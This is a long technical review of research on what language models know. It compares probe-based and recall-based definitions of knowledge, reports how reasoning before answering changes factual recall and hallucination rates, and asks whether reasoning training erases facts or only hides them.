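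The two definitions make some gap inevitable, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests but knows it only if it passes all of four other tests. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 96% of the facts and know only 41%, even though all six tests were equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller.

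Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of its encoded facts, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Requiring both directions accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Faulty questions could account for some of the rest, since one bad question is enough to make a fact count as "not known". After removing the faulty facts they had found, the researchers checked 50 others that three of four leading models had failed, and found errors in 3 of the 50.

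The encoding tests have the opposite weakness, because a model may guess the missing words from the article. The researchers chose facts that should be hard to guess. The small Gemma model encoded only 14.3% of them when given the same articles, which suggests that a weak model can't guess most answers from the text alone. A stronger model might guess more.

Testing models on facts they could not have seen in training would settle the matter, but Calderon and colleagues report no such test. *LUMOS* (2026) objects more broadly that studies of model knowledge, whether they examine replies or activations, rarely check what the model saw in training.

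### What does a probe detect?

A probe learns from examples, so it may succeed because of its own training rather than because the activations contain the fact. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations contain the fact.

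However, the check can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74% on random labels. By this check, it would be the least trustworthy of the probes compared, but the paper's other results suggested otherwise.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of the probe's training data, although they do not report a test with random labels. For marriages, they also made sure that the subject of a training question was never the answer to a test question, because a probe that had learned who one spouse married could otherwise identify the other's partner. A linear probe trained without any questions about the Volvo B58 cannot have memorised who makes it, so these precautions are good evidence that the probe was not relying on facts memorised in training.

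The probe could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like. In its training data, each correct answer matched the reference database exactly, while each wrong answer came from the model at a setting that makes its output unusually varied, so some wrong answers may have been oddly worded. If the probe learned to give tidy names higher scores, it would also score the reference answers higher, because the researchers added them from the same database. Part of the 9% could then reflect the form of the answers.

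*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests that this is a serious concern. In the usual setting, where models generate the answers, a simple baseline using ten surface features of each answer matched or beat probes on new data. Gekhman and colleagues report no such comparison.

The 2026 paper also argues that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. When models judged whether something was valid, the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases almost as well as a probe did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the probe scored 0.076 higher for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 higher for one with 8 billion. The models still gave wrong verdicts because their scores were biased towards one answer, and adjusting a single number corrected this. This doesn't directly refute the 40% gap,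 because the model's own check in the 2025 study ranks answers by nearly the same difference in scores, and the probe still did better.

Some apparent hidden facts could also be due to chance. With four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a probe that ranked answers at random would put a single correct one first a fifth of the time. With 200 wrong candidates, it would do so about once in 200 questions. The 9% is therefore stronger evidence of hidden knowledge for spouses, where the models produced many different names, than for manufacturers.

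*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes another control, which compares a probe on the model's own activations with one on a different model's activations. If both predict equally well whether the model will answer correctly, the signal may reflect how hard the question is. The comparison uses questions that only one of the models gets right, because the outside probe could otherwise rely on the two models' agreement. This is a good test of whether a model has special information about its own reliability, but it is less useful for testing whether a model holds a particular fact, because both models may have learned it.

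Probes can also miss facts. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes separate true from false statements in ten models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple statements almost perfectly. The separation weakened when the researchers added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, although they trained new probes on the altered text. It weakened even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

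*GRADE* (2026) similarly found that adding text that doesn't help answer a question can greatly change a model's activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a fact.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. But they tested natural rephrasings, which are milder than typos or translation, and compared totals over all the facts. If a model recalled some facts only with one wording and an equal number only with the other, the totals would be the same.

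### Clues from options and repeated attempts

Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, with four options. Reverse questions, such as which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, were then no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. The researchers conclude that models hold the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

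Another possible explanation for the result is that once "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can check the link in its original direction, from the band to its bassist. Choosing the right option shows that the model has some information about the link, but not that it stored the link in both directions.

The options can also help a model work out the answer. The options for the bassist include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, the band's guitarist and drummer, so a model that knows their roles has only two names left to choose from. For the band, a model can rule out Friends Again because it appears in the question as the founders' earlier group.

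The researchers matched the wrong options to the correct answer by type and theme, and placed the correct answer in each position twice over the eight attempts. A model that always picked the first option would be right only twice, so it would fail. But if it always picked the most famous name, it would give the same answer all eight times, and its attempts would amount to a single guess. Showing the model the options without the question would reveal how often such habits succeed.

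A model may fail to use a fact it holds even when it is given answer options. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes identified the correct option more often than the models chose it, though the same doubts about what a probe detects apply here.

Repeated attempts make lucky answers more likely. A model that guessed a person's birthday at random 1,000 times would have about a 94% chance of naming the right date at least once. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions with many possible answers. The models still gave a correct answer at least once for 44.3% of the questions, while their most likely answers were correct for 21.2%. The researchers accept that some of the additional correct answers may be guesses.

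Calderon and colleagues require a majority of replies to be correct, which removes most random lucky guesses but not systematic ones, such as always giving a country's capital as a person's birthplace. Lucky guesses also can't explain the cases where a model never produced the answer in 1,000 attempts. The doubts about those cases concern the probe.

### Should an unusable fact count as known?

One could object that a fact a model cannot produce in use is not knowledge. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) defines knowledge as facts or relations that can be "stably reproduced and verified". By that standard, Gemma does not know who makes the Volvo B58 bus. The researchers had to supply the answer "Volvo Buses" themselves and train a probe to select it. A user has neither the answer nor the probe, so Gemma will probably answer that BMW makes the bus.

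The difficulty with this view is deciding which uses count. A model may name a bassist when given the start of an article but fail when given only the question. Calderon and colleagues therefore call such a fact encoded but not known. They suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge is context-dependent recall, which a suitable prompt could bring out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can have a similar effect.

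The most useful definition depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to answer questions without search needs it to state facts reliably however the questions are worded. An answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, or that only a probe can detect, is of no use to them. For a model that checks other people's drafts, recognizing true claims may be enough, provided it also rejects false ones. A system that generates several answers and selects one needs to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A developer trying to improve a model needs to know whether a fact is missing or encoded but not stated, because the remedies differ.

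Privacy calls for the broadest definition of knowledge. If a model is supposed to have forgotten someone's address, stating it correctly even once in 1,000 attempts is a failure, and a trace of the address in the model's activations is a reason to keep testing. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues warn that hidden knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

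## How does reasoning before an answer change what a model recalls?

Reasoning before answering can help a model state facts that it misses when it answers directly. This is surprising for short factual questions, because most of them don't require working anything out. A model can break 17 × 24 into easier steps, but no series of steps leads from "men's World Cup of 2022" to "Wout Weghorst". Reasoning adds nothing to the weights, so it should help mainly when the weights already store the answer but the model fails to retrieve it.

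### The same weights with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on or off in these hybrid models. The weights are the same either way, so a difference in the answers can't come from a difference in stored facts.

The models answered the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, all without search. EntityQuestions fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?", so a model is unlikely to fail because of difficult wording. The researchers chose the same four types of question as in the Volvo study.

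They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. Their main measure, pass@*k*, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *m* of *M* sampled answers were correct, it is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*M* − *m*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. With a large *k*, pass@*k* shows which answers a model can reach at all, even if it rarely gives them.

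Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of questions. The advantage often grew with the number of attempts, and on SimpleQA Verified reasoning nearly doubled some of Qwen3-32B's pass@*k* values. The researchers conclude that reasoning lets models recall some answers they effectively could not recall without it.

One lucky guess in 100 attempts gives a perfect pass@100, so reasoning could also have raised the measure just by making the answers more varied. Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation on models including the two Gemini 2.5 models and rejected it as the main cause. With reasoning on, a larger share of a model's answers to the same question was correct, which more random variation would not produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

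Gekhman and colleagues summarise each comparison in one number by averaging the relative gain in pass@*k* over all *k* from 1 to 100. They weight each gain in proportion to *k*, so about three-quarters of the weight falls on values above 50. By this measure, the weakest model gained most from reasoning, and all three models gained more on SimpleQA Verified than on EntityQuestions. The difference between the two benchmarks depends partly on using relative gains. On a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more percentage points on EntityQuestions (about 11 against 7), but its relative gain was larger on SimpleQA Verified (about 35% against 25%) because it started from a lower score there.

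The researchers also checked whether the gains came from the few questions that need several steps. About a tenth of the questions in SimpleQA Verified are labeled as requiring reasoning or multiple steps, and reasoning before answering did not clearly help more on those than on the rest. There are only about 100 of them, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports a similar comparison on two older question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of questions where the model's answer contained a reference answer.

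| Model | TriviaQA, off | TriviaQA, on | Natural Questions, off | Natural Questions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Reasoning raises scores by 6.9 points on average, but the smallest model barely benefits. To switch reasoning off, Ma and Hewitt forced each model to produce an empty block of reasoning. A model that has learned always to reason first may answer poorly under this condition, so its scores with reasoning off may understate how well it could recall facts directly. This is less of a concern for hybrid models because their developers train them to answer both with and without reasoning.

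Calderon and colleagues had already sorted facts by whether a model encoded them, so they could check which ones reasoning recovers. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts that they did not seem to encode. If reasoning worked mainly through clever guessing, the two rates should be closer.

Reasoning also added more percentage points for obscure facts than for popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 for the most-viewed. But the model had missed far more of the obscure facts without reasoning. Reasoning recovered about 55% of the missed obscure facts and 73% of the missed popular ones, so obscure facts remained harder to retrieve.

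### Extra tokens give the model more computation

A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. When it answers directly, it must start the answer after a single pass over the question. Every token of reasoning adds another pass, and later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. Reasoning could therefore help even if its words contained no useful information.

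To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original reasoning, and had the model answer again. The table shows the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
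| Real reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, filler produced well over half of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, real reasoning did better than any amount of filler.

The model might perform better in reasoning mode regardless of what the reasoning contains, because its training included more examples of that mode. The researchers controlled for this by writing "Let me think." only once. This kept the model in reasoning mode with little extra computation, and it did consistently worse than with the full-length filler. Some of the gain in the table may still come from the mode, but the difference between the short and long filler must come from length.

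One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not run, and then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single sentence. A model that recalls the approximate period could guess the right year, so this example is weaker evidence than the results over all 1,000 questions.

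On SimpleQA Verified, performance rose as the filler text lengthened to about 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Other studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains for two open-weight models that weren't specially trained to reason. On questions that require recalling two numbers and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This fits the computation explanation, since a model that reads from left to right can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

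However, *Think Fast* (2026) reports that filler had practically no effect when frontier models answered a range of benchmarks without written reasoning, though repeating the question helped some of them moderately. Neither study tested plain recall of a single fact, and *Think Fast* tested models outside their reasoning mode. The effect that Gekhman and colleagues measured may therefore depend on a model having learned to use its reasoning tokens for computation.

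### Related facts make the answer easier to retrieve

Filler never fully replaced real reasoning, so the words of the reasoning must also matter. When the researchers read the reasoning on these simple questions, they found that the models mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches and recalled related facts, with few logical derivations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that stating related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept can bring associated ones to mind, an effect they call factual priming.

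To test the idea, the researchers used another model to extract the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. They deleted facts that only repeated the question, along with any statement that gave away the correct answer or presented the model's own answer, right or wrong, as the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. For comparison, they had it answer again with meaningless text of similar length in place of the facts.

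The facts clearly outperformed the meaningless text, and even with reasoning off they recovered most of the pass@*k* gain from full reasoning. Performance improved further when the list replaced the reasoning in reasoning mode. On EntityQuestions, this short list matched full reasoning with far less computation.

The filter kept facts that mentioned the correct answer without connecting it to the question, so a model could have picked up the answer from them. The researchers repeated the test after removing every fact that contained the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text. A stricter filter can't remove every clue, because facts can point to an answer without naming it.

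One example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Answering directly, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the tenth king from this list and gave the other nine entries to the model with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. Given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king, so the list helped in a way that extra computation alone did not.

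The list may help because it resembles the text the model learned the fact from. An article on Nepal's monarchy would probably name the kings in order, with Birendra tenth. When the model lists the first nine, it gives itself a similar opening to continue, which is close to the completion test that Calderon and colleagues used.

### When the chain contains a false fact

The same process can also produce a wrong answer, because the model writes the intermediate facts itself and may get them wrong. Suppose its list of kings included a prince who never reigned, between the sixth king and the seventh. Every later king would move down one place, and the model would name the ninth king, Mahendra, as the tenth. It would do so even though the final step followed correctly from the list and the name Birendra was still in its weights. Some other errors, such as a wrong year for the third king's coronation,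 would still leave Birendra tenth.

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in up to 100 reasoning chains per question to see how often false facts and wrong answers occur together. They used a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search access, to judge each fact. They called a chain clean if all its facts were true and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded chains without facts and chains with facts that the checker could not classify as true or false.

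| Share of chains that led to a correct answer | Clean | With a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps overstate the harm that false facts do. A model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The checker also had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so obscure subjects could produce more apparent errors as well as more wrong answers. The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

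So they also compared clean and hallucinated chains within each question that had at least ten of each kind. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated chains against the share after clean ones and fitted a line. If the shares were equal, every question would fall on a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which the researchers take as evidence that false facts lower accuracy even when question difficulty is held constant.

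But random error in the clean shares would also flatten the line. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each clean share came from ten chains, an ordinary fitted line would have a slope of about 0.83 even if false facts made no difference. With 50 chains, it would be about 0.96. The average difference between the two shares would be a better test, because random error does not bias it.

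Even a clear difference within questions would not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because an early bad guess in a chain could cause both. Inserting a false fact into a sound chain and generating the answer again would test the cause directly. gpt-oss-20b invented evidence for an award date, which shows how such errors can build on each other, but this is a single case.

### Choosing chains without false statements

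If clean chains lead to better answers, selecting them should raise accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues used answers they had already collected to estimate the gain, calculating how often an answer would be correct if drawn only from certain chains.

| Chains used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

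Keeping only reasoning chains that state facts, all of them true, raises scores by 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. About two-thirds of the SimpleQA Verified gain comes from excluding chains that state no facts.

The result comes from a simulation that relies on a search engine to check every fact. A system with search could usually look up the answer itself, so the method has little direct use in a closed-book setting. The researchers see more promise in training, where a developer could reward a model for stating true facts as it reasons. The model would then need no fact-checker when it answers.

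A model's activations can't yet easily replace the search engine. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, taken between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. The probe was good at predicting which questions a model would get right, but much worse at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

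### Why more reasoning does not steadily help

In Zhao and colleagues' study of 14 models, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. This doesn't contradict the gains above, which came from switching reasoning on, because most of the study's comparisons are between a little reasoning and a lot. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none. The gains may come early, once a model has had enough computation and has recalled the most useful related facts. After that, further reasoning gives it more opportunities to add false claims.

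The studies also measure different things. An answer that appears in 3 of 100 attempts raises pass@100 but usually won't appear when the model is asked only once. Reasoning can therefore make many more answers reachable while changing a published score much less.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found a similarly uneven effect in long answers. Their test starts from 950 questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model reads each answer and asks two follow-up questions, which makes three turns per conversation. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge then extracts claims and searches the web for the sources. The hallucination rate is:

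false or unsupported claims / all claims that the judge extracted and could verify

This is another denominator, which excludes questions the model declined. The table shows the results for legal questions without web search. The judge took at most five claims from each answer, and so at most 1,500 for each setting. The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims | False or unsupported claims, approx. |
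|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

For GPT-5.2, switching reasoning on made a large difference, but the rate then rose 4.7 points from low to medium effort before falling again. That rise may be partly chance. If the roughly 1,450 claims per setting were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points, but up to 15 claims come from the same conversation, so the true margin is wider.

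Opus 4.5's rate of false or unsupported claims hardly changed at high effort, but its answers contained more claims, so the number of false or unsupported ones rose by about a fifth. The true increase could be larger, since the judge never took more than five claims from an answer. Fan and colleagues say extra effort has limited benefit because stronger reasoning tends to produce longer, more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each claim had a 30% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with three claims would be free of errors 34% of the time, and one with five claims only 17%.

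Reasoning did not help every model. Averaged over the four subjects, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

### Long conversations and one-line answers

A SimpleQA reply doesn't contain the extra claims that a long answer does. A model may reason for 3,000 tokens and still reply only "Wout Weghorst", and the grader checks only that reply. False statements in the reasoning affect the score only if they change the answer.

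Errors can also carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. Each SimpleQA question starts a new conversation, so a mistake in one answer can't affect another.

HalluHard also defines errors more broadly than SimpleQA. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, so a true statement with a bad citation fails. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no search cited a faulty reference for 28.1% of claims, and the cited source did not support the content for 73.8%. A model could know a paper's main result and still fail because it cannot reproduce the details of the text, but it would get full credit on SimpleQA, which does not require a source.

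A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a closed-book test. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects, including works by little-known artists and works that never existed. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more of the questions, particularly those about real but obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's model tended to decline fewer.

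### What an on/off comparison can show about recall

If a model repeatedly answers more questions correctly with reasoning than without it, over many questions and attempts, luck can't explain the gain. The model's weights must contain something that makes the additional correct answers possible. For models like Gemini 2.5 Flash, some failures in direct answers must therefore have a cause other than missing facts.

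When a model answers a question correctly only with reasoning or only without it, failed retrieval is not always the cause. The model may have inferred the answer from related facts, or declined to answer in one mode and guessed correctly in the other. Since pass@*k* counts an abstention as a miss, a comparison should report abstentions separately. If the model fails in both modes, the fact may still be in the weights, because both attempts may have failed to produce the right cue.

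Comparing a model's scores with reasoning on and off reveals little about what reasoning training did, because both scores come from the model after that training. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with reasoning off and 50% with it on. These scores don't show whether training changed direct recall. If the model answered 45% correctly without reasoning before the training, its direct recall got worse and reasoning more than made up for the loss. If it answered 40%, its direct recall did not change.

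Training may change how a model answers both with and without reasoning, so switching reasoning off does not restore the earlier model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), for example, studies models trained by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions from direct recall, without any written reasoning. To separate the effects of training and reasoning, a researcher has to test the weights from before and after training, each with and without reasoning.

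## Does reasoning training erase facts?

Some reasoning models answer far fewer factual questions correctly than the models they were trained from. The studies that report these drops do not show that training erased the facts. In other experiments, reinforcement learning raised factual scores even on questions whose answers it had not taught. Finding out why a model no longer gives a particular answer requires a series of tests on the model before and after training, and outsiders can run only some of them on closed models.

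### How training can make an answer disappear

The same weights in a model contribute to many facts and skills, so an update that improves the model's mathematics can also change its answers about football. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a model correctly names Weghorst in 60% of its attempts at the World Cup question and wrongly names van Dijk in 20%. Later training could make "Weghorst" no more likely than any other footballer's name, in which case the fact would be gone. It could instead lower "Weghorst" to 30% and raise "van Dijk" to 45%. The model's most common answer would then be wrong, but it would still sometimes give the right one. Or training could leave these percentages unchanged and only make the model more cautious.

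*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorise some of their own false answers during training that includes reinforcement learning. A model could therefore come to favour a false answer even if the true answer has not become weaker.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many apparent losses are recoverable. In controlled experiments with synthetic data, they found that the first updates on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old task without erasing that knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that earlier studies restored lost abilities by changing the prompt or briefly training the model on a few old examples.

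### Training recipes that lower factual scores

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with related models that do not reason. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. Some developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of long reasoning, and then reinforcement learning. Others use only one of the two. The table shows accuracy before and after reasoning training for eight of the pairs.

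| Recipe | Comparison model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
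| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained in both stages scored higher than their comparison models on both tests. The other eight mostly scored lower, and some of the drops were far larger than any between successive commercial models.

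Yao and colleagues trained none of these models themselves, and they acknowledge that the models differ in size, training data and developer as well as recipe. The comparisons are weakest for the successful recipe. DeepSeek-R1's training started from a base version of DeepSeek-V3 that the researchers could not easily run, so they compared R1 with the finished DeepSeek-V3 instead. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same weights with reasoning on and off, which does not measure an effect of training.

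Scores also fall partly because models fail to finish an answer. Yao and colleagues found that in some wrong answers the model kept repeating the same flawed line of thought, while in others it ended its reasoning with one answer and then stated another. Asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation and never gave a valid answer. On TriviaQA, 14.7% of the model's wrong answers involved repetition and 4.3% a mismatch between reasoning and answer. Together, these errors affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model knew the answer to all of these questions, about 7.6 points of its 20.1-point fall would need another explanation.

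To check for forgetting, Yao and colleagues measured how much training had changed the models' weights. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its TriviaQA accuracy rose while DeepMath-Zero's collapsed. Large weight changes therefore do not reliably cause large losses in accuracy. But the check can't rule out erasure, because an average does not show which weights changed, and a small change to certain weights might cause a large loss.

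They also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, and reported that the probes did worse on models trained in a single stage. That result needs confirmation because nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error.

A second study, *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025), reports losses that grow as training continues. It used reinforcement learning to train models on one of three subjects: programming in less common languages, school mathematics or commonsense questions. Each model was then tested on the other two. The models' reasoning first grew longer and later shrank. Once it began to shrink, performance on the other subjects fell quickly and kept falling with further training.

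Singh and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, but they mainly tested skills rather than recall of facts. They also did not check whether the abilities would return with a different prompt or more attempts. The shorter reasoning may have caused some of the fall, if brief reasoning that suited the training subject carried over to subjects that needed more.

Neither study, then, separates lost facts from failed recall. Both compare total scores, and neither retests the questions that a model stopped answering correctly.

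### Counting losses and gains separately

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions models answered correctly before training but incorrectly after it, and how many changed from wrong to right. They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks.

Reasoning training applied to a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Few answers changed from right to wrong overall, but losses were moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. Training an instruction-following model on a small set of reasoning examples produced few gains or losses. Results with large sets varied, and the researchers found no single factor that explained them.

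Models trained heavily on code lost many answers, but some of the losses came from how they formatted their replies. When the options were numbers, some models replied with the number instead of the letter the test required. Others put the answer inside Python code, where the grading program could miss it.

Guessing also produces changes in a multiple-choice test, and Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of them. With *k* options and accuracies *a*₁ before training and *a*₂ after, they estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as:

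((1 − *a*₁) / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − *a*₂)

The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. Multiplying them assumes the two are unrelated, which makes the estimate too low when a model guesses at the same questions both times. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions before and after training, and its knowledge does not change. It knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. Before training, it guesses right on 6.7% of all questions. After training, it gets three-quarters of those wrong, which is 5% of all questions. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so the remaining 3.7% wrongly counts as forgetting.

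Harmon and colleagues caution that even a loss that remains after correction may mean that the model still holds the answer but fails to produce it. Their results are good evidence that cultural and general knowledge suffer more than mathematics, but not that the weights no longer contain that knowledge.

### Lost answers that a different prompt recovers

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined lost answers more closely, but for another kind of training. They fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested their general knowledge. The TriviaQA score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but on a subset of questions asked both with and without answer options, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. If the training had erased a third of the model's facts, the model should also have become much worse at choosing the right answer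 from a list.

Chen and colleagues then read 300 replies to questions that the model had answered correctly before the fine-tuning but not after. Of these replies, 77.3% failed a strict comparison with the reference answer because they were wordy or badly formatted. When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

The experiment shows that a model's factual score can drop 21 points while most of the facts remain easy to elicit. But it did not involve reasoning training, and a SimpleQA grader would have accepted many of the replies because it ignores differences in wording. A similar drop on SimpleQA would therefore be harder to attribute to format.

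### Training that improves recall

If training can hide facts, it should also be able to uncover them. Ma and Hewitt tested this on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained to reason. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, giving full reward for an exact answer and half for a reply that contained it. The table shows how often the model's answer contained a reference answer. The middle column is for the model trained instead by supervised fine-tuning on its own reasoning from questions it had answered correctly.

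| Test | Before | After fine-tuning on its own correct reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Before this training, the model claimed that Canada had never had a woman prime minister. Afterwards it named Kim Campbell.

The main evidence that the gains did not come from newly learned facts is that scores also rose on tests that were not part of the training. Ma and Hewitt do not describe removing test questions that shared a fact with the training questions, so some overlap is possible. The 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. On TriviaQA, the score rose by 27.1 points when answers had to match exactly but by only 9.9 points on a more lenient measure, so much of the larger gain must come from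 shorter, tidier answers.

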